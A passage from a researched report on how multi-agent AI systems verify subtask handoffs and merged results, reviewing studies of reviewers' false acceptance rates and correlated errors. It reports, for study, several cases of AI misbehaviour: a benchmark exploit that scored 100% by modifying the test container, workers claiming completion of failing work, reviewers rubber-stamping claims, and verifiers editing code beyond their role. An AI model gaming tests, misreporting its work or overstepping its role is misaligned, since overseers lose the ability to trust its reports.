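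Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with two other versions, one with no checks and one in which a general reviewer checked each result against its instructions. The last column shows VeriMAP in a single pass, with no retries or new plans after a failed test.

| Task set | No checks | General reviewer | Planner's tests | Planner's tests, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
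| Competition maths | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 32.0% |
| Hard programming | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 31.1% |
| Questions across news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 75.4% |

On school maths, most of the gain over the version without checks remained even when the system did not act on failed tests. That part of the gain must have come from something else, such as better plans or the named inputs and outputs, which the version without checks also lacked. Acting on failures mattered more on hard programming and competition maths, where retries and new plans added more than nine points.

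The planner's tests also missed many errors. Xu and colleagues appear to report error rates as shares of all tasks. On hard programming, the general reviewer wrongly accepted programs on 71.6% of tasks. Its system got the same share wrong, so the reviewer seems to have approved every bad program. The planner's tests did better, wrongly accepting 23.0%. On competition maths, they wrongly accepted 55.4%, nearly all of the 58.8% that VeriMAP got wrong. If these rates describe final answers, they leave out errors that the tests caught and the workers then repaired.

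Planner-written tests can make a system worse. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the system with a general reviewer and 84.4% for a single agent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer planners may write better tests. But a planner that misunderstands the goal will probably put the same mistake in both the subtask and its test.

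### Retry, reassign, replan or stop

The right response to a failed check depends on why the work failed. In the storage study, some agents used a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. Those files would never have arrived, so the controller called the agent again with the correct identifier. When the request was correct but the transfer was slow, the controller waited. It stopped after three rounds or two minutes and recorded the task as unverified.

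All 56 healthy copying runs eventually succeeded, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. Orzechowski and colleagues calculate that a controller that always waited would have completed at most 40 of the 56. Calling the agent again every time would have repeated work unnecessarily in 13 runs.

Retrying without a proper check can increase false success. In *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*, Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 kinds of normal and faulty runs of a system that publishes maps. The publishing step could succeed even when the map was blank or contained an error message.

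| Arrangement | Correct maps | Justified stops | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Check of the published map | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Retries and repairs | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The remaining runs failed without claiming success. Retries alone raised false successes from 8 to 10 because two more runs got past a temporary publishing error and then produced bad maps that nobody inspected. The check alone found bad maps but couldn't fix them. With both in place, the system still accepted a readable map made from the wrong source. Huang and colleagues built the cases to exercise these mechanisms, so the counts aren't estimates of failure rates in real use.

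Giving the repair to a fresh worker can fix more failures, but it can also break more working code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of up to 20 requests. When a request left tests failing, an agent in a new conversation received the specification and a message that verification had failed. Depending on the model, the share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request rose from 8–30% to 28–60%. The rate at which agents broke working code also rose for every model, by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points. The new conversation contained none of the earlier discussion, so the agent had to figure out how the code worked before repairing it. Rerunning the tests that used to pass would at least reveal such damage.

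An agent can also spoil good work while rechecking it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by adding trial content to the live branches of a project. It left the content there and failed a task it had passed without the extra check.

Zhang and colleagues found that a separate reviewer gave better value than sending agents back to check their own work. On 31 command-line tasks with seven models, three designs that rejected the agent's first claim of completion raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points, at 1.60 to 1.76 times the original cost. Four designs with a separate reviewer raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. The reviewer ran on a cheaper model than most of the workers did, which probably explains part of the saving. The reviewer could also give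 the worker a specific fault to fix. In one case, it tested an arithmetic underflow that the worker hadn't tried and found a minus sign that broke the required record format.

### When every handoff passes

Suppose the check of the booking record shows that the room payment failed, and the worker then pays $950 with another card. All three bookings now pass, but the trip is $100 over the cap, which no check of a single booking could reveal.

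The main objection to relying on handoff checks is that every check can pass when the combined result is wrong or even impossible. If the cheapest suitable flight, hotel and room cost $1,050 each, no set of bookings can meet the cap, yet each worker can pass its own check. Checking each booking more carefully doesn't help. Neither does comparing bookings in pairs, as Heng's proof about loops shows for the general case. Three passes might even raise an orchestrator's confidence in the trip.

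Handoff checks still make each part more likely to succeed, though the objection is right about what they can guarantee. In the earlier example, a goal has 20 independent parts, each with a 95% chance of success. If checks catch four out of five failures and the workers repair them, each part succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance that all 20 succeed rises from 36% to 82%.

Early checks also help locate faults and stop them from spreading. A failed check points to a particular subtask during the run. When the automated methods in Chen and colleagues' study looked for the faulty step after the run, they found it at most a third of the time. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, executor and critic in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. They recommend checking results at each handoff and separately checking the final output against the user's request.

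Elina (2026) describes Maat, a commercial system that checks handoffs against a fixed set of rules and doesn't use a language model to judge them. In a simulated insurance workflow, it stopped a payment of €1,310 when the policy allowed only €810. It can also store values from earlier handoffs, and it caught one product listed at three different prices. That check goes beyond a single subtask, but somebody had to know in advance that the prices should match.

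### What the checks cost

Checks take time and money, and some reject good work:

| Check | Change in cost | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates (Liu) | 0.9 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens, 2.3 more seconds and $0.0025 more per run | None of 66 runs that started with all the evidence |
| Repeated state reads (Orzechowski and colleagues) | 5–17% more spent on model use, for the two models measured | None; all 106 healthy runs completed |
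| Planner's tests (Xu and colleagues) | Roughly $0.001 more per task than a single agent | 21.6% of hard programming tasks; 0.4% of school maths |
| Fixed rules (Elina) | 17–53% less spent on model calls in workflows where real faults stopped runs early | 35 of 94 stops |

The table leaves out some of the work. The storage study needed about 32 reads of the service for each healthy copying run, and its cost figures exclude those reads. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, fault-free runs needed two to three times as many operations with all the controls on. A model reading the full record judged worse than Liu's fixed tests in both directions. It held back 21 of the 66 runs that were ready to finish and let 18 of the 66 unready runs stop.

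Fixed rules can be wrong too, and they repeat the same mistake every time. Elina first reported that Maat improved all six of her test workflows, but a later audit found that her scoring had counted false alarms as successes. A setting carried over from earlier runs caused most of the 35 false alarms by making the checks too strict. In eight cases, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as the allergy list of a patient with no allergies, as missing information. If each false alarm counts as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it.

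Small error rates add up across a run. If each of 20 checks wrongly rejects 2% of good results, and these mistakes are independent, about a third of flawless runs will stop at least once. Elina recommends first running new rules in a mode that records what they would have blocked but lets the work continue. Developers can then correct the rules before they interrupt good work, but the workflow is unprotected in the meantime.

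## How is a merged result checked against the original goal?

An end-to-end check compares the merged result with what the user asked for. Developers use a test program, a reviewer that works through a checklist, or a reviewer that operates the result as a user would. Many add a loop that repairs whatever fails the check.

### From the request to a verdict

A full check has six steps:

1. Go back to the user's own words and list everything they require.
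2. Turn each requirement into a criterion that some piece of evidence could settle.
3. Examine the merged result, or run it.
4. Record a verdict on each criterion, with the evidence for it.
5. Send each failure to the subtask that can fix it, or to the planner if no single subtask can.
6. Check again after the repairs.

The list has to come from the request because the plan may be wrong. If the orchestrator had left out the meeting room, a list taken from its plan would contain only a flight and a hotel, and both would pass. A list taken from the three briefs would contain three limits of $1,200, and a $3,100 trip would meet all three.

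To avoid this, the orchestrator in Missions, a product from the coding-agent company Factory, writes a "validation contract" before it divides the work into features. The contract is a list of testable statements about how the finished software should behave. Luan (2026), in *How Missions Work*, explains that planning the features first would let the planned implementation influence the contract. Alvoeiro, in *The Multi-Agent Architecture That Actually Ships*, a talk about the same product, adds that every feature must be responsible for at least one statement and that the features together must cover the whole contract. Like a table that gives every requirement an owner, this doesn't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down.

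For the business trip, the list might begin like this:

| Criterion | Evidence | Subtasks involved |
|---|---|---|
| All three bookings exist | The airline's, hotel's and venue's records | Each one separately |
| The total is $3,000 or less | Three prices and any fees | All three |
| The traveller can get into the hotel on arrival | Landing time and desk hours | Flight and hotel |
| The traveller lands in the right city before the meeting | Flight and room records | Flight and room |

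A handoff check can test the first criterion on each booking separately. The other three depend on facts from more than one subtask, so they can be tested only on the merged trip unless the orchestrator has already turned them into quotas or more detailed briefs.

The original trip fails on the first three rows. The unpaid room goes back to the room worker, but the overspend goes to the orchestrator, because a cheaper flight, hotel or room would fix it and no worker can decide which to change. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends repairing a local defect locally and then rechecking it. When a prerequisite changes, it recommends revising the plan and checking everything that depends on that prerequisite. It also recommends that an agent inspect the current state before repeating an action whose outcome is uncertain. If the venue had taken the payment but its reply had been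 lost, paying again could reserve the room twice.

Repairs can cause new failures. Suppose the room worker pays the $950 with another card, and the orchestrator replaces the hotel with a $900 one whose desk is open all night. The total falls to $2,950 and the traveller can check in. But if the first hotel charges a $60 cancellation fee, the trip costs $3,010, and the orchestrator will find this only if it checks the total again. Where suppliers allow it, the orchestrator could avoid this by holding all three bookings unpaid until the check has passed.

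### The chess program and the repairs to ChatDev

ChatDev produced a chess program that was unusable because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found similar lapses in other cases, where many reviewing agents did only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled or contained leftover "TODO" comments, even when told to verify the work thoroughly.

One request to ChatDev was "Write me a two-player chess game playable in the terminal". A reviewer can easily check for two players and a terminal, but most of the requirements are implied by the word "chess". The reviewer has to turn that word into specific criteria, such as that a bishop cannot jump over another piece, a player in check must get out of check, and checkmate ends the game. Playing through a short game of known legal moves, then trying some illegal ones, would test several of these criteria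 at once.

Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs to ChatDev, both with GPT-4o, on 32 requests for small programs and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Version of ChatDev | Requested programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8 of 32) | 89.6% |
| Revised role instructions | 34.4% (11 of 32) | 90.3% |
| Repeated review | 40.6% (13 of 32) | 91.5% |

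The paper reports gains of +9.4% and +15.6% on the requested programs. These are percentage points, equal to three and five more programs out of 32. A gain of five programs could be due to chance, and 19 of the 32 still failed.

The cause of the gains is also unclear. The first repair let only senior agents end a discussion, because the agent playing the chief product officer had sometimes ended its talks with the chief executive too early. But the new instructions also told reviewers to look for edge cases specific to each task, so final authority may account for only part of the 9.4-point gain. The second repair replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases with a loop, which ended when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds. The paper's main text attributes the 15.6-point gain to an added check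 against the high-level objective, while the appendix describes only the loop. The experiment can't separate the effect of a better check from that of more chances to fix the program.

Cemri and colleagues also tested two similar repairs on mathematics, running 200 problems six times through AG2, a framework for conversations between agents. The first repair added a separate Verifier, the only agent that could end the conversation. Accuracy rose from 84.25% to 88.83% with GPT-4o and from 84.75% to 85.50% with GPT-4, though the GPT-4 gain was not statistically significant. The second repair kept the original agents and gave them clearer instructions with a section on verification. It worked at least as well, reaching 89.00% with GPT-4o and 89.75% with GPT-4.

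### Reading the result or using it

A test program is the strictest form of end-to-end check and the easiest to repeat after a repair. But it tests only what somebody wrote into it, and it has to run where the workers can't change it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three coding benchmarks, because the official tests ran in a container that the agent or its code could modify.

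A reviewer with a checklist can judge requirements that are hard to check with code. The verifier in HTN-Orchestrate is instructed to list every requirement as answered or missing, then check facts and calculations independently, confirm that values are exact rather than approximate, and finally check the answer's scope and format. Deng and colleagues use this procedure inside subtasks, but it would also suit a merged answer.

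Anthropic sells a version of this to developers. According to *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a rubric that describes each criterion, and the harness starts a separate grader that compares the finished work with the rubric. The grader returns the criteria the work didn't meet, and the agent tries again. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the grader has its own context so that the working agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. The grader can do more than read the work. In an example from *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), it opens every web address cited in a research brief and checks every quotation against its source.

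Some faults are much easier to find by using the product. In experiments with long coding runs, Anthropic asked a single agent and a team of three to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked finished, and the characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the controls. The character definitions were not properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the break was.

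In the team, a planner expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, a generator built them, and an evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. The level editor stage had 27 criteria. If the work fell below a fixed threshold on any of the main grading criteria, the stage failed and the generator received a description of what went wrong. The resulting game was playable, though the run cost over 20 times as much. This is one example, judged by one person, and the planner and the staged work may have helped as much as the evaluator.

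In a later run with a newer model, the evaluator checked only the finished program, a music composition tool. It found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. A reviewer who checked only that the button existed would have missed this fault. The evaluator couldn't hear, so it was less useful for judging the music.

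The evaluator's standard also came from the planner's specification, which went well beyond the user's sentence. If the planner had misunderstood the request, the generator would have built the wrong program and the evaluator could have confirmed that it matched the specification. Adding a reviewer who sees only the original sentence and the running program would guard against that and take little extra work.

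Factory's system uses both kinds of reviewer. Some read the code and the workers' records, and others operate the software without looking at the code. Its contracts can include statements that span several features. In Luan's example, a visitor to a shop's catalogue should see "Sign in for pricing", and after logging in should see the real prices. The login page and the catalogue could each work perfectly on their own even if the prices didn't appear after login. The contract also names the evidence the reviewer must collect, in this case screenshots from before and after login.

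Luan describes a 16.5-hour project to build a copy of the messaging program Slack. The orchestrator grouped the features into six milestones, and reviewers examined a milestone only after the workers had finished all its features.

| Round of review | Milestones that had passed by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 |

All six times, the milestone failed even though the workers had reported every feature complete. The reviewers raised 81 issues, 65 of which blocked progress, and the orchestrator added 21 repair tasks to the original 40 features. Review took 37.2% of the running time. Alvoeiro attributes much of a mission's duration to operating the live software, which is slower than reading code.

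These are a vendor's figures for a single project. Luan doesn't separate faults within one feature from faults between features, and he reports no independent test of the finished product. The reviewers may also have raised issues that wouldn't matter to a user.

### Replanning until the criteria are met

Sending failures back to the same workers is not enough if the plan omitted something. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a system that can also add new subtasks. A planner divides a question into sub-questions and writes criteria for each. Agents answer the sub-questions, in parallel where possible, and a reviewer marks each answer as complete, partial or incomplete. A replanner then repeats weak sub-questions or adds new ones. When a stopping rule applies, another step writes the final answer.

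The paper illustrates this with the question "Why did service quality decline and what is the profit impact?" After the first round, two of five sub-questions were complete. The replanner repeated the other three and added two, on external factors and on correlations in the data. After the second round, six of the seven were complete, which passed the 80% threshold and allowed the system to write the answer. The incomplete sub-question was about customer feedback, which is a significant gap in an explanation of declining service.

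VMAO can stop for any of five reasons:

- Agents have answered at least 80% of the sub-questions.
- Confidence is at least 75% and half the sub-questions are complete.
- The last round improved the results by less than 5%.
- The run has used a million tokens.
- Three rounds have passed.

For more than three-quarters of the questions in the experiment, the loop stopped for one of the last three reasons, meaning that more work was bringing little improvement or the allowance had run out. This may be acceptable for market research, where a report with one thin section is still useful. It would work poorly for the trip, because two confident bookings out of three would be enough to stop the loop. A loop for such a task should require every essential criterion to be met and, if it reaches its limit first, list the unmet ones for the user.

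Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested VMAO on 25 market-research questions:

| Arrangement | Completeness, 1–5 | Source quality, 1–5 | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 seconds |
| Fixed sequence of agents, no review | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 seconds |
| VMAO | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers, and human experts then changed fewer than 15% of the scores. VMAO had also revised its answers based on reviews by Opus 4.5, the same model that later graded them. VMAO used 8.5 times as many tokens as the single agent, and it differed from the fixed sequence in both planning and reviewing. Zhang, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the parts separately, so the value of the review loop is unknown.

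The VMAO paper describes a check on whether the agents' collective results answer the original question. In the paper's simplified instructions, however, the reviewer receives one sub-question, its criteria, its answer and any results it depends on. Only the replanner and the final writing step receive the original question, and nothing checks the final answer once it is written. VMAO's review is therefore closer to a handoff check with replanning than to an end-to-end check. In the business trip example, only the replanner or the final writing step could have detected the overspend.

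Most of the replanner's actions repeated existing sub-questions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues infer that failed tools and poor searches caused more of the gaps than bad planning did. But a reviewer that takes its criteria from the plan is unlikely to detect what the plan left out, so the count probably understates planning mistakes. The researchers recognise the related risk that the reviewer may accept a well-sourced answer to a sub-question that the planner framed wrongly.

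### Evidence for every verdict

A reviewer, like an orchestrator, can mistakenly accept a claim just because an agent made it. Two recent systems guard against this. They were built to judge agent runs in general, for benchmarks and training, and neither was tested on the merged work of several workers. But their methods would also apply to merged work, because an end-to-end check needs verdicts that don't rely on agents' own reports.

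*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, which judges a finished run against a list of criteria. It can query the final state of the agent's environment and the record of its actions. In one example, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replied that it had updated the report. One criterion was that the report's total for Amazon purchases should match the account data.

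Sauron's investigator found $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved. It had to submit each figure as a claim with an exact location, and a separate component checked each claim against the content at that location. If checking a claim requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a passage attributes overspending to one-off purchases, another model call receives only the claim and the passage. A third component accepts the investigator's verdict only if the confirmed claims support it, and stores those claims as a receipt. If Sauron runs out of budget before settling a criterion, it records the criterion as unmet.

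On 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet ones, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts were right. The next-best system, Gandalf, scored 94% and 90% and cost more. The difference was larger when Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version of the same run:

| System | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs flagged |
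|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, given the full record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, given the full record | 74% | 7% |

One type of planted fault was an action that changed nothing, like the failed payment for the meeting room. Sauron detected every fault of this type without a false alarm. The other two systems flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones. They had the full record of the agent's actions but apparently didn't compare it with the final state.

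When Sanayei and colleagues stopped Sauron from using the record of actions, its overall score fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed claim checking, the score fell by only 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. So most of the benefit came from having the right evidence available. All the runs in the main tests came from one agent doing personal-assistant work, and people had written the criteria. Sauron doesn't derive criteria from a request, the step where an end-to-end check most easily goes wrong.

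Veritas attempts that step by having a coding agent write a checking program before anyone has attempted the task. The program can't copy the assumptions of a particular attempt, because none exists yet. The agent is given the task, the initial state of the environment, and a list of the evidence the program will have when it runs, with a rule that the state takes precedence over messages. In one case, a program written without these instructions accepted a customer-service run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database showed no identity check. The Veritas program checked the database and rejected the run.

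Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, all using the same model. On four benchmarks, Veritas's programs agreed best with the official verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the best competitor's. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's Codex did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks they could compare. Most of the attempts used to test the programs were artificial, such as a correct solution, an empty one or one with a corrupted file.

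### What the request leaves out

Every end-to-end check can test only the requirements that somebody has stated or inferred. The user who asked for the trip never mentioned the hotel's desk hours, so a reviewer that took the request literally would confirm that the plan included a flight, a hotel and a room, add up the prices, and approve a trip on which the traveller is locked out.

Requirements that apply to a whole field are the easiest to supply. For example, a customer asking for a refund won't mention that company policy requires the agent to confirm the details beforehand and report back afterwards. Veritas includes a library of 19,603 such rules, mostly for finance and law, and the coding agent searches it for those that apply. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed the library, agreement with the official verdicts on a benchmark of airline and banking customer service fell from 0.79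 to 0.47. However, the airline and banking rules came from other tasks and policy documents in the same benchmark, so the drop shows the value of having the right rules available. A travel company could write a rule about late arrivals, but few general libraries would contain it.

Adding requirements can also make a check too strict. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, Veritas's programs accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions. Its coding agent has instructions to test outcomes instead of implementation details, and to make each test as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Without those instructions, it wrote more tests, and agreement on the customer-service tasks fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same agent reached with no help.

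Written criteria also leave room for interpretation. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human judges' on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and 62 of those differences were over the meaning of the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. In 48 of those 62, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly, often failing a result over a single clause when the judges considered the result good enough overall.

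When a goal is a matter of taste, someone has to choose a standard before the result can be checked. Anthropic judged website designs on coherence, originality, technical execution and ease of use instead of asking whether they were beautiful. The generator received the same criteria as the evaluator, and their wording affected the designs. For example, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look. A user who wanted a plain page would have received one that fit the criteria better than the request.

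Other requirements are known only to the user, who may need a hotel near a relative or be unwilling to fly in the evening. No library contains these, so the orchestrator has to ask. Factory's orchestrator asks the user questions until it considers the requirements clear. It does this before writing the contract, when the answers are still easy to act on. When the evidence can't settle a requirement, Veritas tells its coding agent to report the requirement as unchecked instead of inventing a test. The trip's orchestrator could do the same in its final message by listing the total and the check-in time as confirmed and saying that only the traveller can judge whether the hotel is convenient.

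## How reliable are the agents that review merged results?

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, approving bad work and rejecting good work, and its overall accuracy can hide both. If 90 of 100 results are good, a reviewer that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the 10 bad ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the false acceptance rate on the worker's actual errors.

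TeamBench has a separate Planner, Executor and Verifier, and a grading script also judges every result, so the Verifier's judgments can be checked against the script's. Only the Executor does the work, so there is nothing to merge, but the Verifier still has to compare the finished result with everything the user asked for.

### How often TeamBench's Verifiers were wrong

Kim and colleagues tried three small commercial models in every combination of the three roles, for 2,025 runs on 25 tasks. They could compare the Verifier's verdict with the grader's in 1,083 of those runs.

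| Verifier | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

The 95% interval for the 49.4% false acceptance rate runs from 45.9% to 52.9%. It is probably too narrow, because the runs repeat the same 25 tasks. The rate also depends on how many verdicts each model returned. Each model was the Verifier in 675 runs, but the table has 553 verdicts from GPT-5.4 Mini and only 199 from Gemini-3 Flash. If the three models were weighted equally, the rate would be 58%.

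The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or Verifiers that never finished. Counting these as rejections of failing work lowers the false acceptance rate to 22.3% (384 of 778 + 942). This is a reasonable estimate of how much bad work would get through a harness that releases nothing without approval. The lower rate doesn't show better judgement, because a Verifier crash counts as a rejection. The calculation also assumes that all 942 results were bad. If 28% of them were good, as in the runs with verdicts, the rate would be about 26%.

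Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the grader. Kim and colleagues audited their tasks and kept those where the grader had accepted at least one known solution and the models' pass rates differed. On those tasks, the false acceptance rate was lower, at 38.7%. This may mean that some graders for the excluded tasks were wrong, or just that the remaining tasks are easier to review. In other benchmarks, Zhang, Bai and colleagues, who built Veritas, confirmed defects in the official graders of 27 of 82 tasks by running counterexamples. Some of the failing work that TeamBench's Verifiers approved may also have missed only one check.

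### How bad work gets approved

Kim and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the 384 false acceptances. Some Verifiers, most often Haiku 4.5, approved the work without looking at the Executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini-3 Flash, repeated the Executor's claim of completion without checking it against the requirements. Still others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. In a separate comparison, Verifiers attempted such rewrites 256 times when only their instructions defined their role, and 72 times when the operating system also blocked their edits.

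Because the Verifier can't run tests, it also has to judge any requirement that the Executor didn't test by reading the code.

Haiku 4.5's leniency as a Verifier seems to have come partly from the role or the procedure. Kim and colleagues also had the same three models judge 285 runs from the specification, a summary of the work and the Verifier's sign-off. Haiku passed 11% of them, slightly fewer than the grader's 14%, while Gemini-3 Flash passed 53%. The runs were different, so the comparison with Haiku's record as a Verifier is loose. The three models' verdicts hardly agreed, scoring 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa. When the models were shown the grader's verdict, agreement rose to 0.74. An orchestrator that tells its reviewer "all tests passed" may bias the review in the same way.

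People over-approved as well. In 11 sessions with human teams, the Verifiers approved every submission, but none passed all the checks when Kim and colleagues graded them later. The researchers could not fully reproduce one of the checks in that grading, so some submissions may have been correct. The median submission passed 83% of its checks.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose 60 of 100 merged results are bad. A reviewer with a false acceptance rate of 49.4% approves about 30 of them. If it also rejects 19% of good work, it approves about 32 of the 40 good results. The user then receives 62 approved results, and the share that are bad has fallen only from 60% to 48%.

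That calculation combines the average false acceptance rate with the worst model's false rejection rate. With each model's own rates, 36% of the results approved by GPT-5.4 Mini are bad, compared with 47% for Haiku 4.5 and 59% for Gemini-3 Flash. An approval from Gemini-3 Flash is therefore almost no evidence that the work is good here. For only 5% of approved results to be bad, a reviewer that rejects 6.6% of good work would have to approve no more than about 3% of bad work.

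False rejections matter more when the workers are better. If 10 of 100 results are bad, the first reviewer rejects five of them and 17 good ones.

### Does adding a reviewer improve the work?

TeamBench's Verifier judges the result and can send work back to the Executor. Two analyses of TeamBench runs reach opposite conclusions about whether this helps.

| | Kim and colleagues | Heng |
|---|---|---|
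| Measure | Average partial score | Share of tasks passing every check |
| Models | Gemini-3 Flash | Six models |
| Tasks | 155 | 28 |
| Effect of removing the Verifier | Up 5.5 points | Down 11 to 12 points |

Both results can be right, because the average score gives credit for partial success and the pass rate counts only runs that satisfy every check. Suppose four runs without a reviewer each satisfy 90% of their checks. With a reviewer, one run reaches 100% and the other three fall to 80%. The average score falls by five points, while the pass rate rises from zero to 25%.

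The choice of model matters too. Gemini-3 Flash, the only model in the first analysis, was the worst of the three Verifiers in the table above. On a set of 90 tasks, its pass rate was 25.6% with a Verifier and 27.8% without one.

Kim and colleagues ran 13 models on those 90 tasks. On average, teams passed 19.3% of tasks with a Verifier and 16.1% without one. But the whole gain came from Haiku 4.5, which rose from 1.1% to 28.9%, and Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 6.7% to 27.8%. The other 11 models averaged 17.7% with a Verifier and 18.3% without. Jumps that large probably reflect something besides good reviewing, especially since Haiku approved most bad work when it was the Verifier.

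One possible explanation is a sign-off file that the Verifier writes at the end of a run. The default grader fails any run without this file, and single agents often never wrote it. Heng found that the full team passed 35.4% of tasks and a single agent with the full specification passed 15.9%. When he counted runs that failed only because the file was missing as passes, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. The grader's rule might also inflate the Verifier's apparent value, since a team without a Verifier has no agent assigned to write the file. However, Kim and colleagues did not penalize a missing file in their figures for the 13 models, so it can't explain the jumps for Haiku and Sonnet. Heng calls his reanalysis descriptive, because adding a role also gives the team more computing power.

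A reviewer can help or harm a run. In the project that mixed three programming languages, the Verifier rejected two attempts that would have broken the build, and the team then passed. In a task based on a bug in Django, a web framework, the Verifier asked for an overly defensive safeguard. The Executor overcorrected and broke a test that had passed, and the team scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a team without a Verifier. Kim and colleagues found that teams did worse than single agents mainly on tasks where the single agent already scored well, and they attribute much of that loss to the Verifier's interventions.

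### A reviewer that only blocks

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a reviewer that can't damage the work because it acts only after the agent has finished. The tasks were simulated retail customer-service requests. The reviewer used the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database.

Even so, the reviewer rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The system accepted a wrong result in 57% of runs without added support and in 21% of runs with the reviewer, which cost less than a cent per run. A weak reviewer can therefore be worth having. But 54 of the 130 results this one did not reject were wrong, and a rejection at the end doesn't reverse a refund or cancellation the agent has already made.

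The reviewer stopped 83 bad results and withheld 16 good ones, so it is worth using if releasing a bad result does more than about a fifth as much harm as withholding a good one. Zhang, Xu and Chen use a different formula, which counts a correct result as a success even if the reviewer withholds it. Their formula therefore overstates the reviewer's value to anyone who needs the result, such as a customer waiting for a refund.

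### Errors that worker and reviewer share

A reviewer built on the same model as the worker may repeat the worker's mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers in the main test.

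All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own.

Even when the models had to answer again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A narrower test worked better, in which the model identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. Medical images are a hard case because checking an answer often requires interpreting the picture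 again, whereas checking the solution to an equation may only require substituting it back.

Using a different model for the reviewer is sensible but doesn't fully solve the problem. In two-thirds of TeamBench's combinations, the Executor and the Verifier came from different companies, yet Verifiers approved about half of the bad work across all combinations.

Adding reviewers has the same problem. If three reviewers each approved 49.4% of bad results independently, and all three had to approve, only 12% of bad results would get through. But if 30% of bad results contained a fault that none of the reviewers could see, a single reviewer could still approve 49.4% of bad results, while three together would approve about 31%. Adding more reviewers like them could not bring that below 30%. Each extra reviewer would also wrongly reject some good results.

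*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a ceiling like this and turns it into a practical rule. The developer collects the worker's errors, has the reviewer judge each one twice, and measures how closely the two verdicts agree. If the reviewer's mistakes are nearly independent, adding more reviews is an efficient way to improve reliability. If they are strongly correlated, it is better to use a different model family, source of evidence or set of tools.

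*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites research showing that panels of model judges make correlated errors. By the usual formula, five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a group of reviewers can still greatly reduce the errors that get through on maths problems, but every question needs a call to each reviewer.

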